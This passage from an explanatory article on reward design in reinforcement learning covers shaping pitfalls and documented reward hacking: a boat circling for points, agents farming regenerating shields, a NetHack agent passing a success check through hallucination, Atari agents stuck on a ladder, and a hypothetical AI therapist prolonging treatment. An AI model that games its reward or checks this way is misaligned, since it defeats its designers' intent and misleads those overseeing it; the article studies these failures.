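The proof requires Φ to be 0 in the final state, and this is easy to get wrong. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example in which an agent chooses between two moves, each of which ends the episode:

- Move 1 earns 0 and leads to a state with Φ = 1,000, so with shaping it earns 1,000γ.
- Move 2 earns 100 and leads to a state with Φ = 10, so with shaping it earns 100 + 10γ.

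Both moves start from a state with Φ = 0. The agent should choose move 2, but move 1 earns more shaped reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. The term γ^N × Φ(s_N) in the telescoping sum causes the error because its value depends on the final state, which the agent's actions determine. If the designer sets Φ to 0 in both final states, move 1 earns 0 and move 2 earns 100, as they should.

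The same mistake can make an agent stop partway through a task. Suppose the potential rises by 10 for each subgoal the agent reaches, finishing the task earns 20, and the agent may end the episode whenever it likes. The designer sets Φ to 0 at the goal but forgets to do so when the agent quits. Leaving out discounting, the returns are:

- Quitting after three subgoals earns 0 from the task and 30 from shaping, a total of 30.
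- Finishing earns 20 from the task and 0 from shaping, a total of 20.

The agent earns more by quitting, even though each extra reward has the form that Ng and colleagues recommend. If Φ is also set to 0 when the agent quits, the last step subtracts the 30, so the agent earns 20 for finishing and 0 for quitting.

Grześ had earlier suggested leaving out the shaping reward on the last step instead. He points out in the 2017 paper that this doesn't work, because the sum then ends with the potential of the second-to-last state, which the agent can also influence.

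Time limits need the same care, because a run that stops after a fixed number of steps can end in any state. In the table of bicycle rides, the run of 50 laps ends 1,000 metres from the goal, where Φ is −1,000. If the designer sets Φ to 0 at the cut-off, the last step adds a shaping reward of 1,000, and the shaping total is 1,000 for all three rides. The same state can keep its usual potential in runs that pass through it without ending there.

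The shaping no longer favours the ride to the goal, but the task's own reward, such as a bonus for arriving, should determine whether arriving is better than circling. If that bonus is the task's only reward, circling earns nothing beyond the shared 1,000, so the agent should go to the goal.

A fall also ends the episode. If Φ is minus the distance to the goal and the bicycle falls 900 metres away, setting Φ to 0 in the fallen state gives the agent an extra reward of 900. Over the whole run, the agent still collects no more from shaping than it would by arriving, so shaping doesn't change the optimal policy. But a learning algorithm that has seen only a few rides might favour falling for a while, so the task needs its own penalty for falls.

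### Choosing a potential

The guarantee holds for any potential, even an unhelpful one. A potential that rises as the bicycle moves away from the goal would leave the optimal policy unchanged, but the agent would probably need much longer to find it.

Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that, for algorithms such as Q-learning, shaping with a potential Φ is the same as giving the agent a first guess at the value of each state. An agent that receives shaping rewards and starts with return estimates of 0 adjusts those estimates exactly as an agent that receives no shaping and starts with an estimate of Φ(s) for every action in state s. Experience corrects a bad guess, but the agent may first spend a long time exploring in the wrong direction.

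The ideal potential is the true value of each state under an optimal policy. With it, the best action in every state has a shaped value of exactly 0 and every worse action has a negative value, so the agent hardly needs to look ahead. But a designer has to estimate these values, because anyone who knew them would already have solved the task.

Klassen describes how Ng and colleagues chose a potential for a grid where the agent starts in one corner, the goal is in the opposite corner and each step gives a reward of −1. A move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise goes in a random direction, so an agent that heads for the goal gets about 0.8 cells closer per step. Dividing the number of cells to the goal by 0.8 therefore estimates how many steps remain, and the negative of that estimate is a sensible potential. When the goal is 18 cells away, the potential is −22.5.

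They also tested a longer task, in which the agent has to collect four numbered flags in order before it goes to the goal. They counted the goal as a fifth subgoal and used the potential

Φ = −t × (5 − n − 0.5)/5

where n is the number of subgoals the agent has reached and t is an estimate of how many steps the agent would need to reach the goal directly. The formula treats the subgoals as evenly spaced and the agent as halfway to the next one. If t is 50, the potential starts at −45 and rises by 10 with each flag. It reaches −5 after the fourth flag and 0 at the goal.

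Without discounting, the agent earns 10 once for each flag and gains nothing by waiting beside a flag or walking around it. This requires the state to include which flags the agent has already collected. If the state included only the agent's position, the potential could not depend on how many flags the agent has collected, and a designer might instead reward the agent for standing where a flag used to be.

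In a larger simulation, with a humanoid robot, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that potential-based shaping led to only marginally faster learning than ordinary shaping rewards. But the potential-based rewards were much less sensitive to their scale. The theorem gives a reason to expect this, since multiplying a potential by 10 produces another potential, which also leaves the optimal policy unchanged. In Klassen's row, by contrast, raising an ordinary bonus from 1 to 3 changed the optimal policy.

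### Rewards that were already wrong

Because shaping with a potential keeps the optimal policy, it also keeps the mistakes in the original reward function. In the earlier example, a subgoal gives 0.1 per step and a goal 100 steps further on gives 20. At a discount factor of 0.99, staying at the subgoal is worth 10 and finishing is worth 7.3. Suppose a designer adds a potential that is 5 at the subgoal, rises along the way and returns to 0 at the goal. The agent now earns extra rewards for setting off, but the returns become 5 for staying and 2.3 for finishing. The gap is still 2.7, and no other potential would change it.

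The designer would have to remove the 0.1 per step or turn it into a reward for first arrival, like the reward for the flags. The designer can do this by converting every existing progress reward into a potential, rather than just adding a potential on top.

Shaping doesn't lengthen the effective horizon, either. At a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 500 steps away still keeps only 0.7 per cent of its value. If the agent must choose between a reward of 1 nearby and a reward of 100 after 500 steps, the distant reward is worth about 0.66, so the optimal agent takes the nearby one. A good potential can help an agent learn to reach a distant goal that is already worth reaching. To make the reward of 100 worth more than the reward of 1, the designer has to raise the discount factor or change the task's own rewards.

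## Game scores as rewards: the boat race and NetHack

Researchers who train agents on video games often use the game's score as the reward function, which saves them from writing one. Game designers award points to guide and entertain people, who usually understand that the aim is to win the race or complete the quest. An agent trained on the score learns only from the points, and in some games it can collect more of them by never finishing.

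### A boat that never finishes

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players earn points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for finishing the race, though most people take the aim to be finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect finishing and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

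The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly hit three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20% more than human players. OpenAI also reports that the agent, which never finished the race, scored more than a boat can by completing the course in the normal way. This shows that the reward is misspecified. The comparison with human players is weaker evidence because they may not have been trying to collect every point.

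Krakovna and colleagues treat the points for targets as a shaping reward, but in OpenAI's account the points came with the game and weren't added to speed up learning. There was no separate reward for finishing the race that would remain if the points were removed.

### Respawn time and lap time

Whether circling scores more than finishing depends on how quickly the targets respawn (reappear after a hit) and how long a lap takes. OpenAI gives neither figure, so the numbers in this example are invented.

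Suppose each target is worth 100 points, and the course has 40 targets and takes 100 seconds to complete. A boat that completes it earns 4,000 points, or 40 per second. A run ends when the boat completes the course or after 180 seconds. The lagoon right beside the start has three targets.

A boat that returns before a target has respawned gets nothing and has to go round again. If a lap takes L seconds and a target takes R seconds to respawn, the time between two hits on the same target is

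L × ⌈R/L⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. The boat earns 300 points in that time. The table compares staying in the lagoon for the whole run with circling for 80 seconds and then completing the course. Going straight to the finish earns 4,000 in every row.

| Respawn time | Lap time | Lagoon points per second | Lagoon for 180 seconds | Lagoon for 80 seconds, then the course |
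|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 5 s | 60 | 10,800 | 8,800 |
| 5 s | 4 s | 37.5 | 6,750 | 7,000 |
| 10 s | 10 s | 30 | 5,400 | 6,400 |
| 20 s | 10 s | 15 | 2,700 | 5,200 |
| never | any | – | 300 | 4,300 |

In the second row, a boat that laps in four seconds instead of five earns less because it arrives too early every other time.

The boat scores highest by never finishing if the lagoon gives more points per second than the course, as in the first row. In the next three rows the lagoon gives fewer points per second, but the boat still gains by circling there until it has just enough time left to complete the course. A designer who checked only whether the boat finished would see nothing wrong, even though it had spent 80 seconds of the race circling.

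A bonus for finishing would only partly solve this. In the first row, the last 100 seconds are worth 6,000 points in the lagoon and 4,000 on the course, so any bonus above 2,000 would bring the boat to the finish line, but only at the last moment. To make the boat race, the bonus would also have to shrink by more than 60 points for each second of delay, because the boat earns 60 points per second in the lagoon.

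If the run has no time limit and the agent discounts its rewards, the boat maximizes its discounted reward by either leaving the lagoon at once or staying forever. With a respawn time of ten seconds, staying is better once the effective horizon exceeds about 72 seconds. At ten decisions a second, a discount factor of 0.99 gives a horizon of 10 seconds, so the boat should finish the race, while a factor of 0.999 gives 100 seconds, so it should stay.

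Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, point out that rewarding a player for collecting items along a path is a reasonable way to encourage the player to follow it, unless the items respawn. They think the boat would probably not have circled forever if the targets had been placed a little differently or the course had no lagoon. A designer therefore can't judge such a reward without also studying the course.

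OpenAI suggests several remedies, including having an agent imitate human players, most of whom try to finish the race, or training it on many similar games so it learns that the goal is to finish. It warns that the second method can also go wrong. An agent trained on racing games with a small penalty for leaving the road might conclude that leaving the road matters little, even where the stakes are much higher.

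### Enemy shields in StarCraft

Any reward that renews itself can have the same effect as the targets in the lagoon. The sight of animated flowers had this effect in Pokémon Red, as did the enemy's regenerating shields in StarCraft II, a strategy game.

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduces a set of small StarCraft battles. On one side, a separate agent controls each unit and sees only what is near it, while the game's built-in program controls the other side. A battle ends when one army is dead or time runs out, and running out of time counts as a defeat for the agents. The true objective is to win as many battles as possible, but the default reward also gives points for damaging and killing enemy units.

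Units of the Protoss, one of the game's three races, have shields that an attacker must remove before it can harm the unit. The shields regenerate if the unit takes no new damage. Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that the agents learned to exploit this by repeatedly letting a Protoss unit's shield recover and damaging it again when they could have killed the unit.

According to *SMAClite* (2023), which presents a lighter version of the challenge, the designers divide the reward by the enemy's total health and shields plus any bonuses, then multiply by 20 to keep the return between 0 and 20. Regeneration can still push it above 20, so a return well above 20 would be a useful warning, although some regeneration also happens in an ordinary fight.

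The bonus for winning does not remove the incentive, because the agents can damage the shields many times and still win at the end, much as the boat can finish late. A larger bonus would make them more careful to leave enough time to win.

Dharna and colleagues mention that somebody patched the exploit, but do not explain how. *SMACv2* (2022), the successor to the challenge, changed the reward to fix a bug through which healing by the enemy could earn the agents a reward. This may or may not be the same patch, and the difference matters. Suppose a shield has 50 points and the agents remove it once per cycle:

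- If healing earns a reward as large as the damage, each cycle earns 100.
- If healing earns nothing, each cycle earns 50.
- If healing costs as much as the damage earned, each cycle earns 0.

Only the last rule removes the reason to wait. Without discounting, it is equivalent to reward shaping in which the potential is the negative of the enemy's remaining health and shields. Removing only the reward for healing would halve the reward from each cycle, but the agent would still gain by repeating it.

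The challenge also offers a sparse reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a defeat, under which damaging a shield twice earns nothing. However, Jakob Foerster, another of the challenge's creators, recalls that in early experiments without shaping, the agents learned to run out of the area in which they controlled their units. The game's built-in program then took over and fought the battle quite competently. Because the agents' rewards were rising, the researchers thought the agents were learning to fight. The designers changed the rules at the boundary so that the program could no longer take over.

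### NetHack and the top of the dungeon

NetHack is a 1987 dungeon game in which the player types commands and sees the dungeon as text characters. The goal is to fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and return to the surface, which players call ascending. Ascending involves about 50 levels, a quest and several special items, and takes hundreds of thousands of steps. A character that dies stays dead, and the next game starts in a newly generated dungeon.

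An untrained agent rewarded only for ascending in NetHack would learn nothing, because it would never ascend. Researchers therefore usually train agents on the game's score, which increases when they kill monsters, collect gold and reach new levels.

*Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) reports on a contest that ran for 144 days and drew 631 submissions. Entrants could train an agent or write a program by hand. The organisers ranked submissions by how many games they won ("ascended"), then by median score, then by mean score. They also varied the starting character, from sturdy Valkyries to fragile Tourists, so a submission could not rely on one strong character.

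They had reasons to use the score. In a sample of 20,000 games in which people ascended, the average score was 6.98 million, so very good play and very high scores tend to go together. But a player can ascend with as few as 12,200 points, and some experts try to ascend with the lowest score they can.

No program came close to ascending, so the median score decided the ranking. The winner, a handwritten program called AutoAscend, had a median of 5,300, which Hambro and colleagues place just above beginner level. That was almost three times the median of the best entry that used a neural network.

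Many teams had found they could raise the median by staying near the surface. The early levels have weaker monsters, and new ones keep arriving, so a character can keep earning points from kills without going deeper. Records of the levels visited suggest that two of the leading neural entries stayed on the first level, apart from accidental falls and teleports. This was also risky, because characters that don't explore can easily run out of food, and many starved.

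Dharna and colleagues write that the agents "learned" to camp on early levels, while Hambro and colleagues describe an intentional restriction. The design of RAPH, the best neural entry and one of the two that stayed on the first level, supports the second account. RAPH used a trained network for fighting and handwritten rules for exploring, so its creators probably wrote the restriction themselves. If so, they were optimising for the contest's ranking, and the agent's training reward may not have favoured camping.

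Some programs also quit a game once their score passed a certain value. The second-best handwritten program quit 44% of its games, and RAPH quit 46%. One reason was the time limit. In the first phase, a submission had two hours to play 512 games, or about 14 seconds per game if it played them one after another.

When programs are ranked by median score, a program loses little by quitting a game that is already above its median, because raising that score further doesn't change the median. For example, suppose a bold program scores 1,000 in 60% of its games and 30,000 in the rest, while a cautious one always scores 1,500. The bold program has the higher mean, 12,600 against 1,500, but the cautious one has the higher median and ranks first. A program in this contest therefore had more to gain from improving the scores of its worst characters than from taking its best ones deeper into the dungeon.

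Hambro and colleagues concluded that many teams had sacrificed progress towards ascending to raise their scores. They suggested that future contests measure achievements along the way. Such a measure would count each achievement once, so killing more monsters on the first level would not raise it.

### The agent that hallucinated its goal

A later NetHack agent had a reward much closer to the real goal but still stayed on the first level. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) trained it to find the Oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down. The task gives a reward of 50 for finding her and nothing before that.

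To help the agent learn, the researchers added a second reward. They showed a language model pairs of messages from the game, such as one saying that a door has opened, and asked which was the better sign. They then trained a reward function to match the model's preferences.

To discourage repetition, the researchers divided this second reward for each message by N^β, where N counts how often the message has appeared in the current game and β sets how fast the reward shrinks. If β is 1, seeing a message 100 times earns only 5.2 times as much as seeing it once. If β is 2, the total stays below 1.65 times the first reward, no matter how often the message appears.

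The trained agent succeeded in about 30% of games, on a task where no earlier method had made real progress without human demonstrations. (Dharna and colleagues put the figure at 40%.) But Klissarov and colleagues found that the agent almost never left the first level. It survived for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose flesh causes hallucinations. It killed the mold, ate it, and then approached another monster without attacking. Monsters look like other creatures to a hallucinating character, so if the agent lived long enough, the monster eventually looked like the Oracle, and the environment marked the task complete.

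The success check tested whether a nearby character appeared to be the Oracle. This works in normal play, where characters nearly always look like what they are. Hallucination changes how characters appear, so another character could pass the check while the real Oracle was still several levels down. The safeguard against repetition could not help, because the agent needed only one false success.

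An agent trained on the task reward alone did not find this trick, and the language model's reward alone led to fairly human play. Klissarov and colleagues therefore call the problem "misalignment by composition". But the flaw was in the check, which would have given a reward of 50 for a hallucinated Oracle under either training method. The added reward made the agent good enough at surviving to discover the flaw.

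### Could the agents have gone deeper?

The programs in the 2021 contest may have stayed near the surface because they were too weak to do anything else, and weakness does largely explain why none ascended. The ranking put the number of ascensions first, so a single one in the 4,096 games of a final evaluation would have beaten every program without one. The mean score would also have rewarded ascending, since one ascension in about 1,300 games, at 6.98 million points each, adds 5,300 to the average. No program could act on these incentives. Only one in 20 of the winner's Valkyries scored above 30,000 or reached level 10, and usually not both in the same game.

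The evidence suggests that the ranking partly explains why the programs didn't go a few levels deeper. The teams deliberately limited how far their programs descended, to protect weak characters and the median score. But the score doesn't always favour staying on the early levels. An agent that Klissarov and colleagues trained on the score alone rushed down the stairs for the points and gold on new levels, before it was strong enough to survive there.

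That agent had its own learning failure. Another agent, trained only on the language model's reward, fought more, lived longer and scored higher, although it was not rewarded for its score.

The Oracle task shows that some trained agents could reach deeper levels. When the researchers counted success only if the agent was not hallucinating, it still performed well but succeeded less often. In the original task, a reworded prompt with almost the same meaning also produced an agent that went down to look for the Oracle. These results came two years after the contest and relied on extra help from a language model, so they don't prove that the 2021 teams could have trained such agents.

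Discounting is another obstacle for agents that learn. If all 6.98 million points arrived at the end of a 100,000-step game, they would be worth about 317 points at the start with a discount factor of 0.9999, and practically nothing with a factor of 0.999. An agent trained this way could prefer a few hundred points from nearby monsters even if it were able to ascend.

In 2026, Dharna and colleagues still describe NetHack as notoriously difficult for learning agents, but they base this on the 2021 contest, whose programs are much older than the language-model agents of 2026. The contest's median of 5,300 therefore doesn't show how deep a current agent could go.

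## Stuck on the ladder: rewards learned from human judgement

When a task has no score and nobody can write a good reward function for it, a program can learn one from people's judgements. A person compares pairs of short clips of an agent and picks the better one in each, and a neural network learns to predict these choices. But people often prefer a clip because it looks promising, so the network may learn to reward the agent for being close to success. If the agent can stay close to success indefinitely, it may earn more reward by doing so than by succeeding.

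### Learning a reward from pairs of clips

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents to play nine Atari games without showing them the score. Each agent first imitated a few games that an expert tester had recorded. It then played by itself, and an annotator compared pairs of 25-step clips (about 1.7 seconds each) from its games.

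A neural network called the reward model gave a number to what was on the screen at each step. Its training assumes that

probability of preferring clip A = e^(total of A) / (e^(total of A) + e^(total of B))

where a clip's total is the sum of the numbers for its steps. If A's total is higher by 1, the annotator should prefer A 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 3, 95% of the time. Training adjusts the numbers until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The agent uses the same numbers as its reward, with a discount factor of 0.99.

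The annotator kept comparing new clips as the agent improved. The full schedule had 6,800 comparisons over 50 million steps, so the annotator saw less than 1% of what the agent did. In most experiments the annotator was a program that preferred the clip with more game points, which let the researchers run many experiments cheaply. In the others, contractors compared the clips.

The table shows average scores in three of the games, with the program as annotator.

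| Game | Expert tester | Agent with the learned reward | Agent with the game score as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |

In Montezuma's Revenge, even an agent trained on the real score stayed far below the expert, so the learned reward explains little of that gap. In Private Eye, the learned reward worked better than the real score.

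### The ladder and the window

Ibarz and colleagues then froze the reward models from their best runs and trained new agents on them from scratch. In these three games, the new agents scored much lower than those in the table, even though a finished reward model should make a game easier to learn. During training, the reward from the model rose steeply while the game score collapsed, so the agents were learning well and the fault was in the reward.

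The researchers published videos of the results, and *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes two of the games. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to use a ladder to get a key, but it stays on the top rung indefinitely. In Private Eye, it moves left and right below a window where a suspect is hiding, and sometimes jumps towards the suspect and misses. In Hero, according to *Specification Gaming Examples*, the agent collects reward for shots that narrowly miss a spider.

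A small error in the reward model is enough to keep an agent on the ladder. Suppose that taking the key is worth 1 and the model wrongly gives 0.02 for each step on the top rung. A 25-step clip of the agent standing there totals 0.5, and a clip in which it takes the key totals at least 1, so the model ranks the two correctly. But with a discount factor of 0.99, standing there forever earns 0.02/(1 − 0.99) = 2, twice the reward for the key. If no other rewards follow the key, any error between 0.01 and 0.04 per step makes standing there worth more than the key but still lets the model rank the clips correctly. This can happen because the clips are much shorter than the agent's effective horizon of 100 steps. With 100-step clips, an error large enough to keep the agent on the ladder would also make the model rank the clips wrongly.

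Marklund and colleagues argue that the agent gets stuck on the ladder because the reward model rewards expected success, although they treat the near misses in Private Eye as a separate problem. In some experiments, however, a program compared the clips by counting points, so it wouldn't prefer a clip because the agent was about to take the key. The frozen reward models probably came from those experiments, since the researchers picked the best of several runs and had only one run with human annotators.

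Poorly timed rewards are a more likely cause. A clip of the agent taking the key usually also shows it on the ladder just before, and a judgement of the whole clip doesn't identify which step earned the points. Ibarz and colleagues found that their learned rewards matched the game score less closely over 25 steps than over 1,000, and think the agents exploited this imprecise timing. *Specification Gaming Examples* also describes the Montezuma model as giving its reward too early.

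Automatic labels may have added to the problem. In some experiments, the researchers paired clips of the early agent with clips of the expert and always marked the expert's clip as better. These labels favour any place that the expert passes through but the early agent doesn't reach, which could include the top of the ladder.

If the annotator is a program that only counts points, more comparisons would correct a badly timed reward. The program rates a clip of an agent standing on the ladder as equal to one of an agent standing on the floor, because neither earns points, and this lowers the learned reward for the ladder. An agent that lingers on the ladder soon produces such clips while the annotator is still at work, but a frozen reward model receives no further corrections. Ibarz and colleagues saw lasting reward hacking only with frozen reward models. When the model kept learning, the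 score sometimes fell for a time while the learned reward rose.

### What the human annotators rewarded

Human annotators can make the error permanent, because someone who thinks the ladder looks promising will prefer it in every new comparison. The contractors had instructions to judge only the outcome visible in each clip, but their choices reflected how they thought the agent should play. Ibarz and colleagues found that the contractors favoured clips where the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. The resulting rewards trapped the agent in repetitive, fruitless behaviour instead of encouraging exploration.

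In Pong and Breakout, the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points, so an agent could gain by letting the ball past and getting an easy hit when play restarted. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalised deaths, which don't lower the game score, and the agent became passive. Labelling mistakes also contributed there. The contractors mislabelled 5% to 10% of the pairs across the games, and Montezuma's Revenge is unusually sensitive to such errors.

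These habits aren't always harmful. In Beamrider, human labels produced better agents than the program's labels, probably because the contractors' preferences shaped the reward in a useful way.

Pairwise choices also record only which clip is better, not by how much. The recorded choice is the same whether a clip worth 10 points is compared with one worth 11 or one worth 100. In Seaquest, where a submarine shoots enemies and rescues divers, this hid how much more a completed rescue was worth than a few kills. The agent also never learned to surface. Ibarz and colleagues had joined all games into one continuous episode and replaced the end of a game with a small penalty, which the agent could more than make up for by staying underwater and shooting. It scored 500, while an agent trained on the real score reached 12,400.

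### Treating value as reward

A person who cares only about winning a game of chess will still prefer a clip in which the opponent loses a queen, because it makes a win more likely. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, therefore model the appeal of a clip as

rewards earned during the clip + value of the state in which it ends

where the value is the future return that the person expects. The training method that Ibarz and colleagues used leaves out the second term. If people's choices depend on it, the reward model has to account for those choices somehow, and it does so by giving extra reward to promising states. Experts who ranked the states of the grid world by hand made a similar mistake when they rewarded being free of thirst.

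Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy show how much damage this can do with an example that has three states:

- In the starting state the agent earns 0 per step. If it tries to move on, it succeeds with a small probability ε at each step.
- At the subgoal it earns −1 per step. It can stay there or move on to the goal.
- At the goal it earns a large reward M and then returns to the starting state.

They judge a policy by its average reward per step over an endless run, so there is no discounting to make the agent short-sighted.

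If M = 100 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always moves on spends an average of 100 steps in the starting state, one at the subgoal and one at the goal. It earns 99 in 102 steps, or about 0.97 per step, which is the best possible average.

Now suppose the proxy reward is correct except that it gives x for each step at the subgoal. Staying there earns x per step and always moving on earns an average of (100 + x)/102, so staying is better if x is above 100/101, or about 0.99. If the reward model gives the subgoal 1% of the reward for the goal, the optimal agent under that model goes to the subgoal and never leaves. By the true reward it earns −1 per step, the worst possible result in this example.

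The longer the agent has to wait for another chance at the goal, the smaller the error that causes this:

| Average wait in the starting state | Best true reward per step | Subgoal reward above which staying is optimal |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 8.25 | 9.09 |
| 100 steps | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 steps | 0.099 | 0.100 |

### How little confusion is enough

Reaching the subgoal saves the agent an average wait of 100 steps, each worth 0.97, so the subgoal's value is about 97 higher than the starting state's, even though the agent loses 1 unit of reward per step there. The goal's value is about 99 higher than the starting state's. A person who judges states by their value would therefore see almost no difference between the subgoal and the goal.

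Marklund and colleagues say that a proxy conflates reward and value if it orders policies in the same way as the mixture

(1 − β) × true reward + β × value

for some β above 0 and at most 1. With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, a β just over 0.02 is enough to make staying at the subgoal optimal. In other words, a proxy that is almost 98% true reward and about 2% value leads to the worst possible behaviour.

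Their first theorem generalises this calculation within the three-state example. For any minimum degree of conflation, however small, if M is large enough and ε small enough, every policy that maximises the average proxy reward earns a true reward of −1 per step. For a minimum of 10%, the proof requires an M above 900 and an ε below about 0.033, but the calculation for M = 100 shows that the failure can begin well before those limits.

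The second theorem explains how a reward model can come to contain nothing but value. It applies to any task with a finite number of states and actions, under these assumptions:

- People choose between clips according to the rewards in the clip plus the value of its last state, with some random error.
- The training method assumes that they consider only the rewards in the clip.
- Each comparison shows two clips of a single move from the same state, and the comparisons link all the states, directly or through other states.
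- There is an unlimited number of comparisons.

The learned reward then equals the value of each state plus a constant. Both clips start in the same state, so the person's choice depends only on the difference in value between the two end states. The training method treats that difference as a difference in reward.

At the subgoal of the three-state example, a person would compare a clip of staying with a clip of moving to the goal. The two end states differ in value by 1.97, so the person chooses the goal about 88% of the time. The learned reward for a step at the goal is therefore only 1.97 higher than for a step at the subgoal, although the true difference is 101. Under the learned reward, staying at the subgoal earns about 97 per step, while repeated trips to the goal earn 1.9.

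Longer clips contain more actual rewards, so the learned reward becomes a mixture of reward and value. Marklund and colleagues write that this mixture also leads to severe misalignment, but the second theorem doesn't cover this case.

### Which tasks are prone to this

Marklund and colleagues name two properties that make a task sensitive to the confusion. The agent can visit high-reward states only rarely, and it can often visit other states that have a high value but earn much less than the average reward. The ladder has both properties, because the agent can take the key only once in each game but can stand on the top rung indefinitely.

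Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for patients with obsessive compulsive disorder. Treatment often starts by asking a patient to resist a compulsion for perhaps a minute, then gradually extends the time. If the AI's reward is learned from comparisons of professional transcripts, it will probably include some reward for each short period of resistance. A cured patient stops coming, which ends the rewards, so the AI may earn the most by repeating the one-minute exercise forever. They expect that a well-meaning provider would notice and fix this, but the AI might then settle on another subgoal.

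The evidence for real systems is thin. The first theorem covers only one constructed example, and the therapist is hypothetical. Marklund and colleagues concede that their definition is probably too narrow, because a real reward model is unlikely to be an exact weighted mixture of reward and value. They still leave a more general theorem to future work in the version published in 2026. They report no experiments with larger systems, and their main real case, the ladder, may have had a different cause.

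### Rewarding good moves instead of good positions

Treating a judgement about the future as reward is sometimes harmless. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* assumes that people judge how good an agent's decisions are, not how promising its position is. An action's optimal advantage measures how much return the agent loses by taking it instead of the best action. It is 0 for the best action in each state and negative for any worse one.

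Using the exact optimal advantage as the reward preserves the optimal policies at any discount factor. An agent can earn at most 0, and it earns 0 only if it chooses a best action every time. In the three-state example, moving on always earns 0, while staying at the subgoal loses 1.97 per step. The paper notes that potential-based shaping produces the same reward if the potential is the true value of each state, so an agent gains nothing by remaining in a valuable state.

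A learned estimate of the advantage is less safe. Suppose every step an agent takes on the way to a goal has a reward of −1. The best move then has an advantage of 0, and a step backwards has an advantage of −2 because the agent needs another step to make up for it. If the estimate is too high by 1.5 for every action, an agent rewarded with it gets 1.5 for the best move and −0.5 for a step back. Each round trip back and forth then earns 1, so without discounting the agent gets the most reward by never reaching the goal. Comparisons between clips of equal length can't reveal this error, because it raises both totals by the same amount.

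The agent can avoid the problem by taking the action with the highest estimated advantage at each step. In this example it would walk to the goal, because an error that is the same for every action doesn't change how the actions rank. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* recommends this approach, which also requires less computation. Marklund and colleagues summarise its experiments as showing that agents do poorly when they use an approximate advantage as reward. The paper's own abstract is milder, calling the mistake "not particularly harmful" once the designer has dealt with one pitfall.

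Marklund and Van Roy object that the advantage depends on what people believe about the task. In their example, a robot should reach a treasure on a grid. A person wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left will reappear on the right, near the treasure, and so prefers a clip in which the robot moves left. A program that knows the real layout, and assumes the person does too, would infer a large reward on the left.

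They propose learning two functions from the choices, one for reward and one for value, and training the agent only on the reward. In the grid example, the person's mistake would show up as a high value on the left, and the reward would remain correct. They prove that the learned reward matches the person's goals if three conditions hold. A reward function must be able to express those goals, the person must prefer whichever clip they expect to lead to the better future, and the person must expect the effects of any clip to fade eventually. Their method also recovered the reward in computational tests where the choices were based on false beliefs.

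But this method also relies on a model of how people choose. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) argues that no such model will be completely accurate, so researchers need to know how much error a method can tolerate. In the three-state example, even about 2% value in the proxy is too much.

An agent can gain by staying close to success only if later rewards count. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* notes that developers who fine-tune chat models on human preferences usually score each reply separately, which amounts to a discount factor of 0. Models trained this way have no incentive to stay close to success. Training an agent on the sum of learned rewards over many steps can create that incentive, as can partial-credit rewards for language-model agents.

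## Pokémon Red: a distant goal and a reward for healing

Pokémon Red is a 1996 role-playing game for the Game Boy that takes a person many hours to finish. In *Playing Pokémon Red via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pleines, Addis and colleagues (2025) trained agents on roughly the first fifth of the game, using a reward function with four hand-written terms. They also trained agents with single terms removed or enlarged to see what each term did. Discounting led agents to choose a poor first Pokémon, and a reward for regaining health kept some of them fighting the same weak opponents instead of moving on.

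### The task and its rewards

The player walks through towns, woods and caves, catches creatures called Pokémon and uses them in turn-based battles. A Pokémon with no health left faints. If all the player's Pokémon faint, the player "blacks out" and restarts at home in Pallet Town or at the last Pokémon Center visited, a place that restores health.

The agents began in Pallet Town, after the game's first errand, with a water Pokémon called Squirtle. Their seven milestones were to reach Viridian Forest, beat the gym leader Brock, reach a cave called Mt. Moon, reach Cerulean City, beat its gym leader Misty, help a character called Bill, and defeat a thief. Across 30 playthroughs, skilled human players took an average of 16,842 steps, or button presses, to complete all seven.

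An episode lasted 10,240 steps, plus 2,048 for every event the agent completed. The agent saw the last three screens, a map of where it had been, the health and level of its Pokémon, and which events it had completed. The reward at each step was the sum of four terms:

| Term | Reward |
|---|---|
| Event | 2 for each trainer battle won or quest step completed |
| Navigation | 0.005 for each map position visited for the first time in the episode |
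| Healing | 2.5 × the fraction of its full health that a Pokémon regains |
| Level | 0.5 for each level, up to a total of 22 across all the agent's Pokémon, then 0.125 |

One event is therefore worth as much as 400 new positions, and healing one Pokémon from zero to full health is worth more than an event.

Pleines and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.997 and trained each kind of agent five times. They report averages from the best point in training. The baseline agent beat Brock in 99% of episodes and reached Cerulean City in 85%, but it beat Misty in only 27%, helped Bill in 11%, and never completed all seven milestones.

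### One button press nearer

In one experiment, the agents started at the beginning of the game and chose their own first Pokémon. Squirtle is the most effective of the three against Brock, but the agents consistently took Charmander. Reaching Squirtle takes one more button press than reaching Charmander, and reaching Bulbasaur takes two more.

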